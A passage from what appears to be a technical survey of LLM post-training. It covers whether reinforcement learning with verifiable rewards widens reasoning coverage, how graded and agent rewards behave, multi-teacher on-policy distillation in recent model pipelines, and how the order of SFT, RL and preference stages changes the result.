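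Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL does not give models reasoning capacity beyond that of their base models. They compared base models with RL-trained versions, using mainly Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for mathematics. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. Tests on code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

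In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every k. They concluded that the base model limits what current RL can achieve, and that imitating a stronger teacher can raise that limit. They also reported that the base model assigned about the same probability to the RL-trained model's solutions as to its own more typical ones, but they tested this on only two competition problems.

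In reply, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, so pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. They counted an attempt only if its answer was correct and a judge model rated its reasoning correct. By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

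But guessing cannot explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues checked by hand each model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. They also saw base models overtake trained ones on code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL, another 2025 study, suggested that earlier runs fell short because they covered a single domain and ended before real exploration could begin. The ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training for longer, though it also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

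In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) traces much of the loss to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the model's chance of solving a problem is 0.01, 92% of groups of eight samples contain no correct answer, so the problem seldom provides a useful training signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the shared weights and can make correct solutions even rarer. Since the exact KL-regularized optimum would not lose these solutions, Zhou attributes the damage to training on small samples. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad mathematics and replaced the GRPO loss with a KL penalty only on problems where all eight base-model samples had failed. Both pass@1 and coverage at large k improved over ordinary GRPO.

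In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 1. Further updates cannot raise it much, but they still narrow the range of answers. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th epochs, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

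Yuan and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although more went from solvable to unsolved. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the difficult benchmarks. A model trained with their full method, which concentrates updates on problems with few or no successes, solved 63.3% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% for the base model and 46.7% for a model trained with GRPO. The AIME has only 30 problems, so these figures correspond to 19, 16 and 14 problems.

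Whether a model learns from failed groups in this way depends on the algorithm. Yuan and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1 and do not subtract the group average, so a group of eight failures still pushes the model away from those answers. GRPO does subtract it, so the same group has no effect. To deal with this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions, and then ran GRPO. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, plain RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points relative to the base models, while the combined method raised it by 9.8 points. Some of that gain must come from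 the teacher, so it does not show what the reward can achieve alone.

The order of stages may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RL to its intermediate checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 rose too. When SFT on the same questions came first, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that SFT, not RL, causes the narrowing. SFT cannot be the full explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues studied went straight from the base model to RL and still lost coverage. Those losses often appeared only at values of k above 32, which Bansal and colleagues did not test.

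Studies of the networks' internals also give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changed the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings may be correct, since the two papers examined different features.

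Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "new" solution. A language model gives every text some probability, so whether a solution seems absent from the base model depends on how many samples are drawn. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. On the evidence so far, standard GRPO-style training on a fixed set of problems mainly reallocates probability, so that the model can solve a few problems it couldn't before but loses more than it gains. Changes to the objective or the data can make training expand the set of problems the model can solve.

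The results also limit what "problem-solving ability" can mean as an objective shared by the training stages. A run that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256 improves one measure of that ability and worsens another.

### Agent tasks and graded rewards

In the experiments above, a model usually writes one answer and a program checks it. An agent instead takes many actions, such as searching files, editing them and running tests, before anyone can score the result. The outcome reward typically gives every token the agent wrote the same coefficient. If an agent fixes a bug and also deletes an unrelated file that the tests do not cover, training reinforces the deletion as much as the fix.

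Long tasks also produce fewer successes. If an agent has to get 20 steps right and has a 0.9 probability of success at each, it completes the task 12% of the time, and about a third of groups of eight attempts contain no success. At 0.8 per step, the completion rate is 1.2%, and 91% of groups have no success. Many agent tasks are therefore rarely solved at the start of training, and according to Zhou, training does the most damage on such problems. Yue and colleagues nonetheless suggest that interaction with an environment could help RL go beyond the base model, because it supplies experience the model could not generate alone.

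Outcomes may also depend on chance. The best achievable p can then be less than 1, although all increasing functions of p still share a maximum if the model can reach its best p on every prompt. Some runs succeed by luck, which a model can't reproduce by imitating their actions. Russo gives an example with two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If a model initially chooses each option half of the time, one round of success conditioning makes it choose the better option 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing it. It would take about 110 rounds for the model to choose the better option 90% of the time.

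Many tasks have no pass-or-fail check, so developers may instead use a rubric (a list of criteria that each add to the score) or ask another language model for a grade between 0 and 1. Models with the same average grade can then differ in ways that matter when a user can sample more than once. For example, a model that always scores 0.5 and a model that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability both average 0.5, but the best of eight samples averages 0.5 for the first and 0.996 for the second.

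In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) extend MaxRL to graded rewards by treating every score as a possible pass mark. Their objective averages the log-probability of exceeding the pass mark over all marks between 0 and 1. With 0/1 rewards, it reduces to log p, the log-probability of success. They tested it on tasks with automatic scores, not on tasks scored by model judges. In one task, a model had to make programs run faster. The model trained with GRPO ended up copying the original program, while the model trained with their method found versions up to 7.7 times as fast, taking the best of 1,024 samples.

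Graded rewards also shrink the set of optima. Equally correct answers get the same score from a unit test, but a judge may give 0.81 to a reply with headings and 0.80 to the same reply without them. The only optimal policy then uses headings every time. GRPO amplifies these small differences because it divides by the standard deviation. If one reply in a group scores 0.81 and the other seven score 0.80, the first gets a coefficient of about 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer among the eight. With graded rewards, this stage therefore does choose between styles, based on the judge's small preferences.

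## Merging specialist models by distillation

A developer who wants one model for mathematics, coding and conversation can run reinforcement learning on all these tasks together. Several 2026 pipelines instead train a separate specialist for each kind of task, then train a single student model to match the specialists. The student's loss measures its distance from the specialists, so the optimum of that loss depends on how they were trained and which one scores each prompt.

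### On-policy distillation in DeepSeek-V4

In on-policy distillation, the student generates a reply, and a fixed teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position of that reply. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, relates the method to older imitation learning, in which an expert advises the learner on situations that the learner's own actions have led to. SFT does not provide this kind of advice. The feedback is also denser than in RLVR, where a reply of a thousand tokens typically gets a single score.

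*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pipeline built around this method. DeepSeek trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each went through SFT on data from its own domain and then GRPO with its own prompts and rewards. Rules and test cases scored the tasks that are easy to check. For the others, the model in training also acted as the judge and graded replies against written criteria. The pipeline for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a stage of RL on mixed tasks. In V4, distillation from more than ten specialists replaced that stage entirely. The student minimizes

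L(π) = Σ w_i·KL(π||π_i),

where π_i is teacher i and w_i is its weight. This is a reverse KL, so the average runs over text that the student writes.

Earlier recipes usually estimated the divergence from each token the student sampled. Suppose the student gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The update pushes A's logit up with a strength of 0.24 if the student samples A and 0.46 if it samples B. The average, 0.35, is the exact gradient. These one-token estimates vary so much that they often made training unstable, so DeepSeek computes the exact value at every position by summing over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all those probabilities for every teacher would take too much memory, so the system stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

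### The target when several teachers score one prompt

Suppose that every teacher scores the same prompt and that the weights sum to 1. The loss is then

Σ w_i·KL(π||π_i) = Σ π(y)·[log π(y) − Σ w_i·log π_i(y)].

The inner sum is the logarithm of the product of the teachers' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. Let Z be the total of this product over all replies, and define

π̄(y) = π_1(y)^w_1 · π_2(y)^w_2 · … / Z.

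Substituting π̄ gives

Σ w_i·KL(π||π_i) = KL(π||π̄) − log Z.

Z does not depend on the student, so the only optimum is π = π̄, the normalized weighted geometric mean of the teachers. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) uses the same identity to replace several distillation losses with a single loss against the combined target.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
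| Geometric mean before rescaling | 0.265 | 0.200 | 0.265 |
| Student's target | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary average | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Even the best possible student matches neither teacher and has a loss of 0.32. It also gives B a higher probability than either teacher does. The geometric mean favours replies that have a reasonably high probability under all the teachers. *DemoPSD* (2026) gives this property as a reason for choosing the geometric mean. If a reply has a probability of 0.5 under one teacher and 0.0002 under the other, the geometric mean before rescaling is 0.01, while the ordinary average is 0.25. The ordinary average would be the optimum if the loss used the forward KL.

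For replies of several tokens, the result also depends on whether one takes the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities over whole replies or token by token. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the two methods generally give different results. Suppose both teachers start with A or B equally often. After A they agree completely, but after B one gives the next two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The student should start with A half of the time under the token-by-token mean but 62.5% of the time under the whole-reply mean, because the latter gives less weight to continuations on which the teachers disagree.

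In one special case, the merged model has a single objective in the second sense (optimality). Suppose every teacher is an exact tilted distribution of the same base model, proportional to π0·exp(r_i/β_i). Since the weights sum to 1, the powers of π0 multiply to π0 itself, and the student's target is

π̄(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(Σ w_i·r_i(y)/β_i).

The merged model is the base model tilted by a weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. Chaining the stages gave the same formula without the weights. In the earlier example, chaining the two rewards gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12. Training two teachers separately and merging them with equal weights gives 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, because each reward counts half as much. With ten equally weighted teachers, each reward would count a tenth as much.

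### Why real pipelines miss this case

DeepSeek's specialists each had their own SFT, so they differ from a common base model by more than their rewards. The effect of SFT can be written as a reward, but that reward only restates the demonstrations. The RL stage may not produce a tilt either. For example, NVIDIA removed the KL penalty from RL in the pipeline of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

Developers also usually assign each prompt to one teacher. The formula in *DeepSeek-V4* sums over all the teachers, but according to the accompanying text, the student learns from whichever expert suits the task, and the system sorts training samples by teacher. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) states explicitly that each prompt goes to exactly one of twelve specialists. The student's target on a mathematics prompt, for example, is then the mathematics teacher rather than the geometric mean, so the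 other teachers don't dilute that teacher's influence.

There is still a function for which the ideal student is optimal, but it consists of a list of teachers and a rule for assigning prompts to them. It does not determine what the student should do with a prompt that belongs to two domains or to none, so it is a poor candidate for a single objective in the third sense (predictive description).

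### How the recipes differ

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe variants of the same method.

| Model | Teachers | Feedback at each position | Other reward in the distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists, trained with SFT and then GRPO | Whole vocabulary | None in the stated loss |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists trained with RL or SFT, and the student's own starting version | Sampled token | Outcome reward, added by default |
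| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Three checkpoints from its own training | Sampled token | None |
| Beam | One agentic expert and one alignment expert | Whole vocabulary | None |

NVIDIA distilled from three teachers partway through a sequence of RL stages, to recover abilities that had declined. The mathematics teacher was the model after SFT, before any RL. The other two were a checkpoint trained on human preferences and one trained on instruction following and several other tasks. Distillation raised the score on the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of chat quality, from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps. Training directly on human preferences raised it to 80.7 in 160 steps. The 52 steps do not include the training of the preference teacher.

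For Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, Reflection assigned science, code and search to the agentic expert, and conversation and safety to the alignment expert. For instruction following and long documents, it picked one of the two experts at random for each reply. On average, this gives the same loss as weighting both experts equally, so the target at each token for these tasks is again a geometric mean.

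*Micius-Flash* (2026) differs more from the others because it uses a forward KL on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with the rest merged into one category. Since each prompt has only one teacher, the KL in either direction is lowest when the student matches the teacher. But the loss doesn't constrain how the student divides probability among the merged tokens.

### What transfers to the student

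On the tasks used in distillation, students often come close to their teachers. MiMo-V2-Flash scored higher than the best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME it rose from 89.3 to 94.1, while its teacher scored 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, while the best teacher scored 51.7. On creative writing it fell from 90.1 to 86.2, although the best available teacher was its own starting version. Beam's student beat the agentic expert on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro (67.1 against 62.2) but trailed it on DeepSWE, also a software benchmark (40.2 against 43.4).

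Smaller experiments can compare distillation with the methods it replaces. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following from one 3-billion-parameter model, then merged them in several ways.

| Model | Average score | Share of the teachers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model after SFT | 25.67 | 0% |
| Plain distillation | 28.05 | 35.6% |
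| RL on mixed tasks | 28.96 | 49.3% |
| Best direct combination of the teachers' weights | 30.46 | 71.7% |
| Rebalanced distillation | 31.24 | 83.4% |
| Three teachers, each on its own domain | 32.35 | 100% |

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed RL or with combining weights. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, however, plain distillation did worse than both, mainly because of the length of the replies. Instruction-following replies averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code, so instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens. Because every token counted equally in the loss, the relative weight of the teachers could depend on something as incidental as the typical length of their replies. Gao and colleagues modified the method by giving the three domains equal shares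 of the loss, shifting weight during training towards domains where the student still differed most from its teacher, and recomputing the student's probabilities before each update.

Disagreement between the teachers seemed to matter less. The most and least confident teachers differed by a factor of more than about 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens. When Gao and colleagues averaged the teachers' log-probabilities wherever the teachers roughly agreed, the average score was 0.83 points lower than with the assigned teacher. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) nevertheless treats conflict as a central problem, after experiments with mathematics, medicine and code. The two findings are compatible because teachers that agree on a given text can still cause conflicting weight changes when each trains the student on different prompts.

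A teacher's own score does not reliably predict how much a student will learn from it. In *Train4Merge*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three teachers that each completed about 23% of a set of smartphone tasks. The teachers and the student all started from the same 9-billion-parameter model. The student recovered 115% of the teacher's gain when the teacher was trained with RL alone, 65% when it was trained with SFT followed by RL, and 44% when it was trained with SFT alone. The less a teacher's weights had moved from the starting point, the more of its gain the student recovered. DeepSeek trained its specialists with SFT followed by RL.

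*MOPD* (2026) reports a similar problem with a stronger mathematics teacher from outside the student's training pipeline. This teacher made training unstable, and one version of the loss collapsed around step 18. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) points to a feedback loop in which each update changes what the student writes next, and so the text on which the teacher gives feedback. A weak student can drift into text where the teacher's predictions no longer help. Training first on the teacher's own text made later on-policy distillation much more effective. Reflection prepared Beam's student this way, with SFT on replies from both experts, and found that SFT alone did not recover the performance of both.

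Matching the teachers on the training tasks also doesn't show that a student will do well on other tasks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, distilled mathematics teachers into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on problems like those in training. On harder competition problems, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from. Many of the teachers had also declined on these problems, but the student of a stronger 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not declined still scored 3.7% below the starting model.

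Combining skills was harder still. In one test, a student learned coding from one teacher and long documents from another, and improved at both. But it scored 44 on questions about long code files, the same as before training, while the two teachers scored 50 and 58. Across three such combinations, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher.

The choice of prompts explains part of the gap. When Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the school mathematics problems with broader material and used the 32-billion-parameter teacher, the student beat its starting model on all five mathematics benchmarks. When they added coding prompts with the starting model as the teacher, the score on the 2025 AIME rose by 6.7 percentage points and the score on school mathematics fell by 0.2 points. NVIDIA uses a similar safeguard in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), where the student's starting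 checkpoint is the teacher on 5% of the prompts in the first distillation stage. Distillation also preserved more of the original ability than mixed RL did, with an average loss of 11.2 points on the harder problems, compared with 15.7 for mixed RL.

Reflection looked in Beam for a related failure it calls "split-braining," in which a student behaves like one expert or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. The team hid difficult reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations and found no significant drop in performance. But models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert.

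### What the last loss contains

For a single teacher, minimizing the reverse KL is the same as maximizing

E[log π_i(y|x)] + H(π),

where the first term is the average log-probability that the teacher gives to the student's replies, and H(π) is the entropy of the student's distribution. Neither term mentions a human preference, a unit test or a correct answer. These affect the student only through the teacher's probabilities. This holds for the distillation losses of DeepSeek-V4, Solar Open 2 and Beam, but MiMo-V2-Flash adds an outcome reward, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 returns to ordinary RL after distillation.

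Human judgment reaches Beam's student model through several intermediate models. Annotators compared replies, and Reflection used their choices to calibrate a reward model. The reward model scored the alignment expert during RL, and the expert's token probabilities then trained the student. An error at any of these steps can carry over to the student. At one point, training on customer-service tasks led the alignment expert to ask unnecessary follow-up questions, so the team changed the expert's reward to discourage them. If Reflection had distilled the earlier version, a student that asked fewer of these questions than its teacher would have had a higher loss, even if every user preferred it.

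## How the stages interfere and why their order matters

Because each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, running the same stages in a different order can produce a different model. An example with a single weight θ shows why. Let the two losses be

L_A = ½·(θ − 1)² and L_B = ½·(θ + 1)².

Loss A is lowest at θ = +1 and loss B at θ = −1. Training starts at θ = 0, and each stage moves θ 90% of the way to the minimum of its own loss.

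| Training | Path of θ | Final loss A | Final loss B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 → 0.9 → −0.81 | 1.64 | 0.02 | 1.66 |
| B, then A | 0 → −0.9 → +0.81 | 0.02 | 1.64 | 1.66 |
| Both together | stays at 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In either sequence, the second stage more than undoes the first, and the loss trained first ends at over three times its starting value of 0.5. Longer stages increase the sum of the two losses, which would reach 2 if each stage covered the whole distance. Order does not matter when each stage is an exact tilt of the previous model, but this does not hold for SFT or ordinary gradient steps.

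### One gradient step on each loss

The same calculation works for a model with billions of weights. Let η be the learning rate and g_A the gradient of loss A at the starting weights θ0. Let H_A be the Hessian of loss A, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes when the weights move. g_B and H_B are the same quantities for loss B.

A step on A moves the weights by −η·g_A. This changes the gradient of B from g_B to about g_B − η·H_B·g_A, so after a further step on B the weights are

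θ_AB ≈ θ0 − η·(g_A + g_B) + η²·H_B·g_A.

In the opposite order, the last term is η²·H_A·g_B. Subtracting one result from the other gives

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²·(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B).

Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* that the error in this approximation is of order η³. In the one-weight example, g_A is −1, g_B is 1 and both Hessians are 1, so the bracket equals −2. With η = 0.9, a step covers 90% of the distance, and the formula gives −1.62, exactly the difference between −0.81 and +0.81.

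The expression in brackets is called a commutator, or Lie bracket. It is zero if the two losses depend on separate sets of weights. Multiplying it by the gradient of a third loss predicts which order will leave that loss lower. In *Commute Your Domains*, Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025) applied this idea to pretraining in two languages, and Sweeney turned it into a method for choosing the order of data sets.

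In Sweeney's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with one step per data set, the formula correctly predicted the better order in 98.1% of 480 SFT comparisons and 98.9% of 356 DPO comparisons. With 20 steps per data set, its accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%. In a separate test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy was 65.3% after 50 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. Sweeney trained only 1% to 2% of the weights in most of these tests and always compared data sets under the same kind of loss. The formula explains why order matters, but it cannot predict the result of swapping two stages that each last thousands of steps.

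The choice of optimizer can also make order matter more. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and uses them to scale each step. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) shows that the same gradient can therefore count for more or less depending on when it occurs. Reordering the data can change the weights in proportion to η instead of η², which is a much larger effect when η is small. With AdamW, Sweeney's original formula was right only 57.1% of the time after 20 steps.

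These running averages can also affect later training. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) compared models that had reached matched performance by different routes, then trained each for ten more updates. The model from one route responded more strongly. Swapping the two models' averages of squared gradients, but not their weights, reversed this difference. Developers who start each stage with a fresh optimizer avoid this particular effect.

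### SFT before or after reinforcement learning

*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proves one theorem for each order of the two stages. Both theorems assume that the stages draw their prompts from the same distribution.

The first theorem covers SFT followed by RL. It assumes that SFT has matched its data exactly and that RL then reaches the tilted distribution, with the SFT model as its reference. The SFT loss then rises by

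log Z − E[r]/β,

where the average reward E[r] is taken over the SFT data and Z is the constant that normalizes the tilt. This amount is the forward KL from the SFT data to the tilted distribution, so it is positive unless every reply in the data has the same reward. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the SFT loss rises by 0.27 nats with β = 1 and by 3.75 nats with β = 0.25.

This theorem depends mainly on its first assumption, that the model already has the lowest possible SFT loss. Such a model cannot change its distribution over replies without raising that loss. If the model has not yet fitted its demonstrations, however, RL could in principle improve it on both the SFT and RL objectives.

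For RL followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues assume that RL has reached a local maximum of average reward, and that near this maximum the reward falls at least in proportion to the KL divergence from it. If SFT then moves the model by some minimum amount, the reward must fall. Many verifiable tasks violate the second assumption, because when two methods are both correct, SFT can shift probability from one to the other without changing the reward. Niu and colleagues also prove, assuming only that SFT moves the model by at most D nats, that the reward can rise by no more than R·√(2D), where R bounds the size of the reward, which still allows SFT to help.

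They tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, using 10,657 English sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The model earned +1 for a correct label and −1 for an incorrect one. When GRPO followed SFT, the SFT loss on test data rose abruptly and ended above the base model's. When SFT followed GRPO, the average reward dropped sharply to 0.343 (about 67% accuracy), below the base model's 0.385 (about 69%). The experiment covers only one small model and one narrow task, and the theorems do not predict that either measure will end up worse than in the base model.

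These results show that neither the SFT loss nor the reward can be the objective shared by all stages of such a pipeline, since each gets worse while the other improves. But a higher SFT loss doesn't necessarily make a model less useful. Olmo 3's benchmark average kept rising through DPO and RL, although neither stage included a way to keep the SFT loss low.

A later stage can repair damage from an earlier one. In the preliminary study *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game where the goal is to make 24 from four cards. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in a separate test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model reached 17.5% on the changed rules early in SFT, fell to 9.0% as SFT continued, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 19.7% to 17.1%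 and recovered to 19.7%. When SFT went on too long, RL could not restore the lost ability.

### Training in sequence compared with training jointly

In an earlier paper, *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied DPO followed by SFT, the order that results when someone fine-tunes an already aligned model. They simplified the model so that only its last layer learns, which makes both losses convex, so neither has a local minimum that could trap training. They proved that for some data sets, the weighted sum of the two losses stays a fixed distance above its minimum however long each stage runs, as it does in the one-weight example.

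Choosing at random between a DPO step and an SFT step at each update removes the gap. After T steps, the distance from the joint minimum is at most a constant times log T/√T. The theorem about sequential training shows that bad cases exist, but not how common they are.

Their experiments with Llama-3-8B used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the models' answers with reference answers from a preference data set. Sequentially trained models won 57% to 66% of these comparisons, while models trained on both losses together or in alternation won 82% to 88%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all the models scored between 72% and 76%, so sequential training did worse mainly on the preference comparisons. Computing both losses at every step took up to 58% more time than training in sequence, but alternating between them took little extra time. Joint training, which later proposals extend to more stages,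 is therefore a practical alternative for these two losses.

### The same preference stages in both orders

Two stages with the same kind of loss can also interfere. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one preference and then on another, and repeated each experiment in the opposite order. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here about 1% of the total. The table gives the percentage of test pairs for which training strengthened the model's preference for the better reply. The original model scores 50% by definition.

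| Order of training (data set) | First preference, after stage 1 | First preference, after stage 2 | Second preference, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1 | 55.4 | 59.7 |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| Verbose, then coherent (HelpSteer2) | 86.1 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| Coherent, then verbose (HelpSteer2) | 66.0 | 57.0 | 83.9 |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3 | 57.4 | 95.4 |
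| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6 | 95.9 | 58.7 |
| Instruction following, then honesty (UltraFeedback) | 85.1 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| Honesty, then instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 82.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |

The largest loss was on HH-RLHF, where harmlessness training removed 68.8% of the average margin that helpfulness training had built. On UltraFeedback, each stage instead improved the preference trained in the other. Training on instruction following alone raised the honesty score to 84.3%, which suggests that the instruction-following and honesty labels favor similar replies.

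The final scores show the effect of order more directly. On HelpSteer2, the final verbosity score was 80.1 when verbosity was trained first and 83.9 when it was trained last. On HH-RLHF, starting with harmlessness gave better final scores on both preferences. Across the four data sets, swapping the stages changed the final scores by 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Bhandari and colleagues used one random seed and between 422 and 1,000 test pairs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Each second stage used the first stage's output as its reference, so exact tilts would have given the same model in either order, and any real difference means the training departed from exact tilts.

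The second stage can make the first preference much weaker even when their gradients don't point in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients, where −1 would mean direct opposition, and found averages between −0.007 and +0.028, which means the gradients were almost perpendicular.

Stages can still interfere when their gradients are perpendicular, because losses curve. Take the loss w1² + w2² at the point (0.1, 0). A move to (0.1, 1) is perpendicular to the gradient, yet it raises the loss from 0.01 to 1.01. Near the end of a successful first stage, the gradient of its loss is small, so curvature largely determines how much later weight changes raise that loss.

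### What one stage leaves for the next

Order can matter more when the stages train the model in different ways. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with SFT, RL and on-policy distillation in different orders. The base model averaged 18.9% on six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, while its 14-billion-parameter teacher averaged 42.1%.

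| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distillation only | 29.2% |
| Brief SFT, then distillation | 35.3% |
| RL, then distillation | 28.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 33.4–36.8% |
| Distillation, then RL | 38.5–43.1% |

The RL-trained model scored 38.5% before distillation and lost about ten points during it. Its KL divergence from the teacher kept falling throughout that decline, so the distillation stage was reducing its own loss. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would have scored 42.1%, so the student's score fell even as it became more similar to a better-scoring teacher.

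Models trained with distillation and then RL scored 10 to 15 points higher than models trained with RL and then distillation. Order may not account for all of that gap, because Acikgoz and colleagues used different mathematics problems for the preparatory and final stages, so swapping the stages also swapped the data. The comparison between SFT and distillation as preparation for RL is cleaner. Both kinds of model began RL at similar accuracy, with the SFT models slightly ahead on average, but every distilled model finished higher after 260 steps.

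A model's score after one stage can be a poor guide to its score after the next. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO, an RL method. For Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Repeating the same SFT data for eight passes gave better scores after SFT than two passes did, but visibly worse scores after RL. Training only on the shortest examples had a similar effect. The SFT model's loss on held-out reasoning examples and its pass@k for a large k were better predictors of the final result than its score after SFT.

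In companies where one team handles SFT and another handles RL, the SFT team may hand over a worse starting point for RL if it picks the model with the highest score.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem when they varied the SFT loss. Of the losses they tried on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the one that gave the best score on logic puzzles after SFT gave the worst after RL. They attribute such reversals to demonstrations that continue in ways the model would rarely generate, so RL seldom revisits what SFT taught. Their remedy gives less weight to a demonstration's tokens when the model assigns low probability to the text that follows. With the same demonstrations and RL, this raised the model's accuracy after RL from 13.1% to 38.3%.

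### One list of losses, different models

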